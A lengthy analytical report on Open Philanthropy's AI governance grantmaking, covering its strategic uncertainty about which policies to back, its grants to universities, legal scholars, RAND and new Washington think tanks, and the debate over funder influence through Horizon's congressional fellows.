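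That would have mattered less if he had known which policies to support, because people can work well on a goal without sharing the funder's reasons for choosing it. But he did not know, and he found it hard to define research projects that would help him find out. Researchers who don't start from a longtermist perspective often approach the question differently, so their answers might not have been what he needed.

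He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, including whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thought they might agree even less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more of them. He said that settling on a strategy had been easier in pandemic preparedness.

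Several people, including Muehlhauser, had done research to try to settle which policies would help, but had made little progress. The work he had found most informative included forecasts of AI progress from OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Open Philanthropy had produced or funded much of this work, so his praise is weak evidence that its research money was well spent.

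He advised readers to build skills and credibility for what he called an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to security and technology officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to companies with enormous computing resources. This gave field-building a clearer purpose, because someone who joined a government in 2021 might be senior enough by then to influence those decisions.

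A reader, weeatquince, who had worked on long-term decision-making in government, disagreed with the essay's pessimism. The reader wrote that hardly anyone seemed to be doing serious work on intermediate goals, and that progress had not been difficult. The reader thought one sensible goal was to make sure that the people who govern AI could make good decisions when they needed to, and that this goal led directly to policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

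Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private over the years, but it had rarely convinced anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Veterans disagreed even about whether to make governments generally smarter about AI. Some who objected thought this would do little harm but wouldn't be very important either. That objection also applies to the grant to CSET, by far the largest on his list that was mainly for governance.

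### Rethink Priorities and the survey of 53 goals

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and other organizations, for AI governance projects that might inform Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking strategy. Open Philanthropy dates this support to July 2021, the month of Muehlhauser's essay, and followed it with a two-year grant of $2,728,319 to expand the research.

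Open Philanthropy then commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey the field. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, posted in 2023 by two researchers under their forum names, MichaelA and MaxRa, describes the survey as an effort to improve strategic clarity and cites Muehlhauser on the lack of it. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and received 107 responses (47%).

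Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals and what other goals they would suggest. It also asked for each person's "theory of victory", or main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good results. The remaining questions covered the risk of existential catastrophe and the likely date of transformative AI.

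The announcement contained no results, including which of the 53 goals the respondents agreed on. Rethink Priorities kept a summary in a separate folder and at first gave access on request. According to MichaelA, it opened the folder to anyone with the link in July 2023 but kept its conditions on sharing the contents. Any agreement among the respondents could reflect shared assumptions as well as good evidence, because they came from the small field that Muehlhauser had been consulting for years.

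Another survey from the following spring did find broad agreement, but on an easier question. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) covers responses from 51 of the 92 experts the researchers approached in AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. GovAI's *New Survey* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of such companies.

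These results do not remove the doubt about regulation, because an expert can want every leading company to follow a safety practice and still fear that a law requiring it would push development to less careful countries. The respondents also didn't have to choose among the 50 practices the way a funder with limited staff must choose among its goals.

The disagreement about goals has continued since the survey. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues wrote in a later report, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, that the choice of policy objectives still depends greatly on a person's broader view of how to reach a world with powerful AI safely. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Open Philanthropy had also supported through a 2024 grant to Rethink Priorities.

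### The cost of waiting

A funder that puts off choosing which policies to support can also do harm, though grant records won't show it. If a rule would have prevented a disaster, staying out of the debate over that rule makes the disaster slightly more likely.

In the earlier example, the grant with a 40% chance of benefit and a 20% chance of harm is worth 20 units today, and 40 units if research first reveals whether it would be harmful. Waiting for the research is worthwhile if the opportunity has a better than even chance of remaining afterward. But if the research has only a one-in-four chance of giving an answer, waiting is worth 25 units at most, and a 20% chance of losing the opportunity cancels the whole gain. Earlier research had settled so little that the one-in-four chance seems closer to Muehlhauser's situation.

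Open Philanthropy also had reason to think time was limited. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that in 2016 it had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser guessed that crunch time could begin in 2025, four years after his essay.

Even the Nunn-Lugar case is partly an argument against waiting. Carnegie could arrange the meeting because of contacts it had made over years of preparation, which supports Muehlhauser's spending on people and institutions. But Carter also brought a study of a specific danger and helped draft the law, and the contacts would have achieved much less if nobody had known what to put in the bill.

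Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey for advice on which goals to fund, but part of that advice was out of date within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, just as the survey period ended. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that this and other events had opened "various policy windows", and that readers might notice odd omissions in the report.

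Muehlhauser had reason to wait, since a bad law can be very hard to repeal, and he kept working in the meantime. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a later forum post under his username, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His possible examples included government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. His argument supports the decision to train people early, although he was judging the kind of work he had funded. To count export controls as progress, he also had to judge whether they do more good than harm.

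Open Philanthropy's grantees were taking positions on policy long before Muehlhauser had a list of goals. CSET was advising the government on chips and China while he was still unsure which policies would help. Open Philanthropy let the advisers it funded choose their subjects, which left some of the decisions to them, and it still risked supporting a harmful policy.

Paying for research and training was reasonable in 2020, when few politicians were considering laws aimed at transformative AI. The strategy was weaker in that it produced few specific proposals. Open Philanthropy could have paid more people to draft policies and work out when each would help or backfire, without deciding which to support. That would have cost little compared with funding CSET, and the drafts would have been ready when governments became interested. Muehlhauser published his own list of policy ideas in 2023,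 after ChatGPT made the question urgent.

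## University centers and legal scholars beyond Georgetown

Universities suited Open Philanthropy because it did not know which policies to support. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that it left its early grantees, many of them academics, largely free to pursue approaches they found promising. Many of those grantees disagreed with one another about the dangers of AI, and Open Philanthropy saw this disagreement as an advantage.

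Nine recipients at other US universities and legal groups received at least $24.7 million between them for AI governance work, less than half of the founding grant to Georgetown's CSET. One research group at MIT got more than four-fifths of the $24.7 million.

| Recipient | Published awards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $20,339,360 | Research on trends in AI and computing |
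| UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,223,000 | AI standards and risk management |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 | Building an academic field of AI law |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley | $245,000 | AI standards and risk management |
| Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI | $245,000 | General support and a summer fellowship |
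| Stanford University | $120,000 | Workshop on the effects of transformative AI |
| University of Pennsylvania | $110,000 | Roundtables on lessons from financial regulation |
| Touro College & University System | $19,783 | One professor's legal research |

### MIT and the economics of computing

The MIT money supports Neil Thompson, who studies how progress in computing affects the economy. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* dates the first grant, for $275,344, to November 2020. Thompson was to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on how much computing power machine learning methods use, and estimate what deep learning projects cost. Open Philanthropy had doubled the amount by October 2021.

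Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* lists the next grant, about 24 times as large as the doubled one, at $13,277,348 over four years for Thompson to hire staff and expand the lab. According to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, the money launched FutureTech, a group of computer scientists, economists and management scholars. Open Philanthropy added $2,911,324 in July 2023, as Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)* records, and recommended another $3,600,000 in 2025.

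This research matters to governance mainly because it helps predict who will be able to build powerful AI, and when. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years, even if chip prices didn't fall. A law that covered only developers spending at least $100 million would by then miss many companies with equally capable models.

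Thompson was working on these questions before the first grant. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, argued that progress depended so heavily on extra computing power that it would soon become too expensive to continue in the same way. Companies have since spent much more than that argument might suggest. Berger and Oehlsen put capital spending on AI data centers at over $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 amount. More efficient methods, which the paper had said would be necessary, have also helped progress continue.

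Critics have asked why a funder worried about catastrophe would spend so much on this group, one of whose 2024 papers estimates the cost of computer vision systems. That paper alone is hard to connect to catastrophic risk. The case for the grants is stronger given the group's work on progress in language models and on AI's effects on research and development, both of which help people judge how soon transformative AI might come. An economist at MIT can also publish such estimates where other economists will take them seriously. But Open Philanthropy has published very little of its reasoning for these grants, which are by far its largest US university commitment in AI governance after Georgetown.

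### Berkeley's guide for general-purpose AI

The best-known product of Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley is a risk-management "profile" for general-purpose AI. The center draws on the university's schools of law, information, engineering and public policy, according to the Hewlett Foundation, which also funds it.

The profile builds on a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework's four functions are to decide who is responsible for risks ("govern"), identify them in context ("map"), assess them ("measure") and act on them ("manage"). Mapping is fairly easy for a system that does one job, such as screening loan applications, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't know everything people will do with it. The Berkeley researchers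 therefore advised developers to consider foreseeable misuse, test for dangerous abilities and decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable. They published the profile's first version in November 2023 and a revision in January 2025.

About five-sixths of the money for this work went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit that supports academic researchers, rather than to the university. In July 2021, the center received $25,000 (Good Ventures, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards*), while the nonprofit received $300,000 for related work (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards*). In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $20,000 for the center and $210,000 for the nonprofit. In February 2024, the center's grant was $200,000 (Good Ventures, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*) and the nonprofit's was $713,000 (Good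 Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). Open Philanthropy did not publish its reason for the split, but an outside charity can usually hire people and sign contracts faster than a public university.

The whole effort cost about $1.5 million and gave companies specific instructions, but both the NIST framework and the profile are voluntary. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, and a company looking for official guidance would probably start there. The grant entries describe the planned work but not which companies used the grant-funded profile.

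### Why law became a separate subject

Open Philanthropy was funding legal scholarship well before CSET existed. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a $1,536,222 gift to the school in May 2017. The gift funded two fellows for three years under law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re, along with research and meetings. It was larger than the three early Washington grants combined. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, investigated the gift for Open Philanthropy.

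*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (JulianHazell, 2024) opened a public call for applications on July 17, 2024, with law as one of six subjects. The call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving listed "policy development" separately and did not explain why law needed its own category. But the legal work it asked for included finding "concrete legal tools" for broad governance ideas, encouraging sound drafting, and studying liability and antitrust, which suggests a worry that good policy ideas would fail for legal reasons.

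One such reason is that no statute supports the idea. A US agency can require safety tests only if Congress has given it that power. In June 2024, less than three weeks before the call, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. This makes an agency's use of an old statute to regulate AI harder to defend in court. Legal scholars can find out which existing powers are clear enough to use and which gaps only Congress can fill.

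Bad drafting can ruin a policy even when the legislature has the power to enact it. Too narrow a definition of "frontier model" lets developers avoid the law with a small technical change, while too broad a definition puts the same duties on a university lab as on OpenAI. Separately, competing companies that agree to delay a dangerous model might be violating antitrust law.

Liability, or making developers pay for the harm they cause, works poorly for catastrophes, although it seems to avoid some of these difficulties because courts can apply existing law without a new regulator. A company worth $100 billion might have a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $100 million. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it a reason to spend only about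 1% of what prevention would be worth to society.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, has proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for some of that risk while it still had the money. The proposal depends on smaller harms happening before a catastrophe, and on judges or juries being able to estimate a risk that experts dispute. Open Philanthropy gave $19,783 to support Weil's legal research on AI governance, about one-thousandth of what it gave MIT.

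Open Philanthropy also funded efforts to bring more lawyers and regulators into AI governance. It recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute, which tries to build an academic field of AI law. In September 2023, it gave the University of Pennsylvania $110,000 over two years for roundtables led by Peter Conti-Brown, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables*. Experts there would discuss what AI policy could learn from financial regulation, a useful comparison because bank supervisors also watch private companies whose failures can hurt everyone else.

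### The Institute for Law & AI

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent nonprofit that looks much like a university research center. Its founder and director, Christoph Winter, teaches law at Cambridge, and its researchers publish in law reviews. Under its former name, the Legal Priorities Project, it received $170,000 in general support in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support*, and $75,000 from Open Philanthropy for a summer fellowship.

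Those grants together come to less than 5% of the $5.1 million that LawAI spent in 2025. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), LawAI thanked foundations and individual donors but named none of them. CSET publishes a list of its donors, and a similar list from LawAI would help readers judge its independence. Another charitable adviser, Founders Pledge, has also made the case for supporting LawAI in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, praising its mix of research, advice to policymakers and training for lawyers.

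LawAI's core staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025. Its US team studies regulators' existing powers, rules based on computing power, and liability and insurance. Another team works on EU law, and a third develops ideas for problems that more advanced AI may create.

LawAI was busiest in Washington in mid-2025, when Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. It argued that the moratorium had serious problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which is supposed to keep provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. It also briefed congressional staff on the federal broadband money at stake and the lawsuits that states might face. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the rule, let a revised version stay in the bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Byrd Rule argument therefore did not defeat the moratorium, though LawAI's other advice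 may have helped senators see how it would affect their states.

In April 2025, LawAI sent comments to California's working group on advanced AI about definitions, whistleblower protection, and liability. It recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final report in June. The working group had many other commenters, so this, too, is better evidence that LawAI took part than that it changed the result.

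The institute has had a more direct role in Europe, where Winter was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two of LawAI's former research scholars joined that office in 2025.

LawAI's most ambitious academic idea is "law-following AI". Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in the *Fordham Law Review* that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. Ordinary liability punishes a person after the harm, while such an agent would not carry out the illegal order. Winter told the European Parliament that laws have more democratic legitimacy than values chosen by a company. The idea has serious difficulties, because laws conflict and leave room for interpretation, and an oppressive government could write the laws that machines obey.

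In 2026, LawAI is emphasizing what it calls "radical optionality", or policies that keep choices open while the future of AI is unclear. For example, a government might hire technical experts and give regulators the right to collect information before it decides what to restrict. This is a sensible response to the uncertainty that had troubled Muehlhauser since 2020, though a regulator with good information still faces the hard choice of when to act. LawAI has also kept publishing on government AI, and its publication list for May 2026 includes O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

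### What a university adds and what it costs

A university's name is probably the most useful thing it offers a young field, because a senator's aide who has never heard of Open Philanthropy knows what MIT is. Universities also have many students who now want to work on AI. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. A law school could teach far more of these people than an institute with 28 staff.

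A university's permanence is a weaker advantage than it seems, because a research group built on outside money may not outlast its grant. Tenured professors stay when the money runs out, but fellows and research staff usually leave. Thompson's group has received new money from the same funder every year or two, so nobody has yet seen how well it would do without that funding.

Universities also charge for buildings and administration. On US government research grants, this charge is often more than half of the direct cost at large universities, though they usually accept much less from foundations. Open Philanthropy described several of its awards as gifts, including its awards to UCLA and Stanford and its 2025 award to MIT. Universities generally take a smaller share of a gift than of a research grant, and they promise the donor less in return.

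Publication delays matter most when a vote is near. Alan Rozenshtein and two other researchers affiliated with LawAI released a paper on open AI models in August 2025, and the *Wisconsin Law Review* scheduled it for 2026. Legal scholars reduce the delay by posting drafts online. But LawAI could publish comments on a leaked executive order the same month the press reported it, which few law reviews could do.

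A donor also can't tell professors what to conclude. A research center at UC Law SF, a law school in San Francisco, accepts money for a particular area of study but gives donors no right to review or control the results. It says no single person or foundation provides more than 25% of its budget. Such rules make research more believable, but they also let scholars drift toward questions that interest other academics more than the funder. Open Philanthropy accepted this risk when it gave its grantees so much freedom. Research on whether a policy would do good or harm is of little use if the funder can control its conclusions.

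The call for proposals favored projects at established research institutions, such as think tanks and academic labs, and preferred first grants of at least $200,000 a year. These preferences suit a center with several staff better than a law professor who needs a research assistant and a summer free for research. Weil's grant was about a tenth of the preferred minimum.

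## The move to Washington: established think tanks and new organizations, 2022 to 2024

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published a list of twelve policies that he tentatively thought the United States should adopt. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which policies would clearly help. He now wrote that much had changed and that many people had been asking him for such ideas. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months before, and Congress wanted advice on a technology that few of its staff understood.

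### When the strategy changed

Open Philanthropy was already funding work in Washington before ChatGPT's release. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists a January 2022 award of $2,869,940 to train people for full-time jobs in AI or biosecurity policy. They became the first fellows of what is now the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists CNAS, the defense think tank that had hosted Danzig, among the recipients of the year's main AI grants. Both awards fit the older strategy of funding people and institutions without choosing their policies.

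Muehlhauser said the opinions in his 2023 list were his own and not Open Philanthropy's. By the fall, the organization itself was preparing to campaign. On September 29, it opened a large hiring round that included a job leading its US AI policy advocacy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Open Philanthropy expected the new hire to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, and mentioned lobbyists and media campaigns as possible tools. It gave Muehlhauser's ideas as examples of goals to work for and warned applicants that this was "not an academic position". The notice marks a change from 2020, when Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of such goals.

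In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a grantee, published a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A member of Open Philanthropy's governance team recalled in an online question-and-answer session about the hiring round that colleagues had spent a lot of time finding more people to sign it.

Muehlhauser told the same session that it was a mistake not to have begun expanding his team by 2021. He had held off because, for a few years, his strategy was so unclear that he was afraid to create jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022, there was "an insane amount of stuff to do" and he had time for almost none of it. The problem extended beyond his team. Grants for all global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while program staff only doubled, according to Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

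Changes in funding around the same time make it harder to say how much of the new strategy was due to ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did its charity, the Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on reducing catastrophic risks. Many good projects now needed another funder. Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in this area, and it made its first large gift to the RAND Corporation in April.

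The funder's statements link its turn toward policy more clearly to ChatGPT. Berger wrote that the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider possible, had widened significantly, and cited new legislation and government AI safety institutes. He had been surprised by the public's interest but not by the technology. He also said that the 2023 expansion was more about staffing than funding, so the new willingness to campaign came before any large rise in spending.

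The advocacy job may have been hard to fill or keep filled. In early 2025, a nine-person governance team was again looking for someone to lead its US policy engagement and advocacy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*.

### RAND and its president

RAND is a nonprofit research institution that began in the 1940s as an adviser to the US Air Force. Open Philanthropy had earlier given it a $30,751 planning grant for Andrew Lohn's work on assurance. The gift of April 2023 was $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was now RAND's president and could spend the money at his discretion. He used it to start a training program in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed on emerging technology and security.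 Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his work in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House.

The largest gift for this work came six months later, in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among the training program, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists the next gift, $2.5 million in April 2024 for the original two initiatives. Another $5 million followed that year, apparently in July.

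Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $6 million, which Matheny allocated to one unit, the Technology and Security Policy Center. Trevor Levin, one of the staff Muehlhauser had hired, recommended the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. The most recent published gift, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, was $2.5 million in May 2025.

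These six gifts total $32 million. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms, so Matheny had discretion over $46 million in all. This arrangement was fast and did not require specifying each project in advance, but it repeated the main weakness of the CSET grant, which was its heavy dependence on Matheny.

In April 2023, around the time of the first RAND gift, RAND information scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023). He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep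 it off the public internet. RAND later explained that the plan was not yet final.

Muehlhauser's list, posted two days before the email, also included a license for developing the most advanced models. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee later that year. Open Philanthropy had chosen Matheny because it already admired his work, and a funder that picks people who share its concerns has little need to tell them what to write. The agreement among the three men therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy bought a position.

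RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, but its published research is better evidence of independence. Berger pointed to a paper in which RAND reported that current language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Other researchers Open Philanthropy supported had found that such models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. RAND's result weakened one of the most common arguments for urgent regulation, and RAND published it while receiving Open Philanthropy's money.

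### CNAS and Carnegie

CNAS had received several Open Philanthropy grants by late 2023. One, in 2020, was specifically for the researcher Paul Scharre, who has since called for licensing advanced AI. When Politico asked about the funding, CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions on policy. Its scholars can take their own positions, as is normal at Washington think tanks, so a grant for one scholar's work can help promote a policy that CNAS has never endorsed.

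Open Philanthropy reached the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace mainly by funding people to work there. (The endowment is separate from the Carnegie Corporation, which helped bring about the Nunn-Lugar Act.) Open Philanthropy's list of its 2022 technology policy fellows includes two at Carnegie and two at the Brookings Institution, both old Washington think tanks. Other fellows went to a Senate subcommittee and the Pentagon's policy office. Some of the fellowship money went to the host organizations, though earlier donors had paid most of the cost of building the think tanks' reputations, libraries and contacts.

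Karnofsky, who had helped create Open Philanthropy, later left to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, part of an established think tank formally separate from the funder. Open Philanthropy announced the move in its newsletter. By then he had worked on AI safety standards for companies.

### Three new organizations

Open Philanthropy supported the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes scientific, technological and industrial progress, from the beginning. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* records $2,215,000 over 18 months from October 2021 for research and advocacy on subjects such as immigration and science. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the institute who joined Coefficient Giving in 2026, dates it to 2022, so the grant preceded its official start.

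General support followed in 2023. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)* lists an initial $7.8 million over three years, while Open Philanthropy's record of the same title lists three grants totaling $9,341,660. Open Philanthropy filed all of this under innovation policy, although the institute also worked on AI under Watney. A count of its AI governance grants therefore misses one of the new policy organizations it helped start.

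The grants also show how loosely Open Philanthropy coordinated its causes. The institute wanted faster technological progress, while Muehlhauser worried that some ways of speeding it up would leave too little time to make AI safe. In a footnote to his 2023 list, he wrote that he tentatively expected subsidies for chip factories and AI research to do more harm than good. He was less sure about skilled immigration, one of the institute's main subjects, because it moves talent between countries rather than creating it.

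In the 2026 announcement of Watney's hiring, Coefficient Giving said that the institute had "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning that it had changed policies that would otherwise have stayed the same. A hiring announcement is unlikely to offer a critical assessment. Matt Clancy, who runs the fund that now covers innovation policy, also used to work with Watney at the institute.

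Open Philanthropy funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) directly as an AI governance organization. Its first grant, in January 2024, was $3,011,895 for salaries, other running costs and training for researchers, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* lists a further $828,049 for the same purposes. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists $11.5 million over two years, granted in April 2025 for general support. That is about $5.8 million a year, about 50% more than the two 2024 grants combined.

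Open Philanthropy gave IAPS two smaller grants before making a larger commitment, which was about half as much per year as CSET's founding grant. It also broadened what the money could be used for, from staff and operating costs to anything the institute chose to do.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses more on preparing people for policy work than on publishing papers. It looks for applicants with technical knowledge, trains them in how policy works and helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. A recent Horizon notice describes ten weeks of part-time remote training followed by one or two years of funding, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

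Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they set up a legal entity in 2022. Horizon's spending rose from $222,005 in its first year to $4.2 million in its second and $5.2 million in its third, according to tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million for general support in 2023. Granted AI lists only three other foundations as donors, none of which gave more than $125,000.

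Other large gifts to Horizon are harder to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't name the people who chose Horizon. The stated purpose of the larger sum is "health". Open Philanthropy sometimes pays through donor-advised funds too, so these gifts could have come from it or from new supporters.

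### Whose agenda do the fellows serve?

In October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI. Politico noted in its investigation that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics of the arrangement accepted that it was legal but thought it gave a private donor too much influence.

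Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly separate foundation.

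Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the program does not pursue particular policy goals. He said Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices, and that fellows' opinions on those risks vary. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. Both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress.

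Open Philanthropy's August 2022 description of the fellowship makes the answer on screening less convincing. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", though it also promised ideological diversity and didn't ask for any particular worldview. This wording told applicants what the funder cared about, and people with similar concerns were probably more likely to apply. It didn't test their beliefs, since a person can be interested in a catastrophe and still think it unlikely. Horizon later dropped the wording.

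The host offices gave more reassuring accounts of the fellows' work. Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff, and the House Science Committee said that its fellow worked under policy staff. Young's office said that its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time, which suggests that free labor was not its only reason for hosting one.

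No one has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy instructed a fellow. Its influence came from deciding that Congress should have more people with this training and paying for them. An office short of technical staff will listen to the expert it has, and a donor can affect who that expert is without knowing what they will advise. This makes Skaggs's demand for disclosure hard to reject. Zwetsloot would not say in 2023 how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy would not give a total for its spending on the fellows.

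Critics also suspected a financial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Muehlhauser sat on its board and Karnofsky was married to its president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Muehlhauser held no shares in the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, so Open Philanthropy's grantees were unlikely to be acting on the company's instructions.

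Raji also objected that the attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, a concern that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might give the subject only one serious try. RAND replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. They can, but a Senate office with one AI fellow has to choose what that person works on.

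### What the two approaches offered

The table compares the published awards for RAND and the three new organizations. It leaves out RAND's biosecurity money and the 2022 fellowship award, part of which went to individual fellows and their hosts.

| Recipient | Published awards | Total | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2023–2025 | $32 million | At the president's discretion |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2024–2025 | $15.4 million | Operating costs, then general support |
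| Horizon | 2022–2023 | At least $11.9 million | Mostly general support |
| Institute for Progress | 2021–2023 | $11.6 million | Research and advocacy, then general support |

How quickly an organization could start work seems to have depended more on flexible money and a leader the funder trusted than on the organization's age. New organizations were not clearly slower than established ones. RAND could start within weeks because Matheny had money he could allocate without writing a proposal for each project. Horizon was paying fellows across Washington about a year after it became a legal entity.

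Access to policymakers and the press was a larger difference between established and new think tanks. As president of RAND, Matheny could testify to Congress and publish in the Washington Post, while a new think tank has to build that attention gradually through briefings. Horizon avoided the problem by placing fellows directly in the offices that needed help. It also placed fellows at RAND, CSET and Brookings, so funding for a new organization helped staff established ones, and the fellows worked for employers that officials already knew.

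RAND is also freer to disappoint Open Philanthropy, because it has many other clients, most of them in government. Staff at a young think tank know that their jobs next year may depend on one foundation. In the 2023 question-and-answer session, a participant said that Open Philanthropy sometimes pressed organizations not to disrupt the status quo. A governance staffer denied that the team wanted to preserve the status quo, but acknowledged that it would tell people who asked when it thought a planned action might be counterproductive. Muehlhauser told the session that grantees' policy opinions sometimes contradict one another. Still, advice from a main funder is difficult to ignore.

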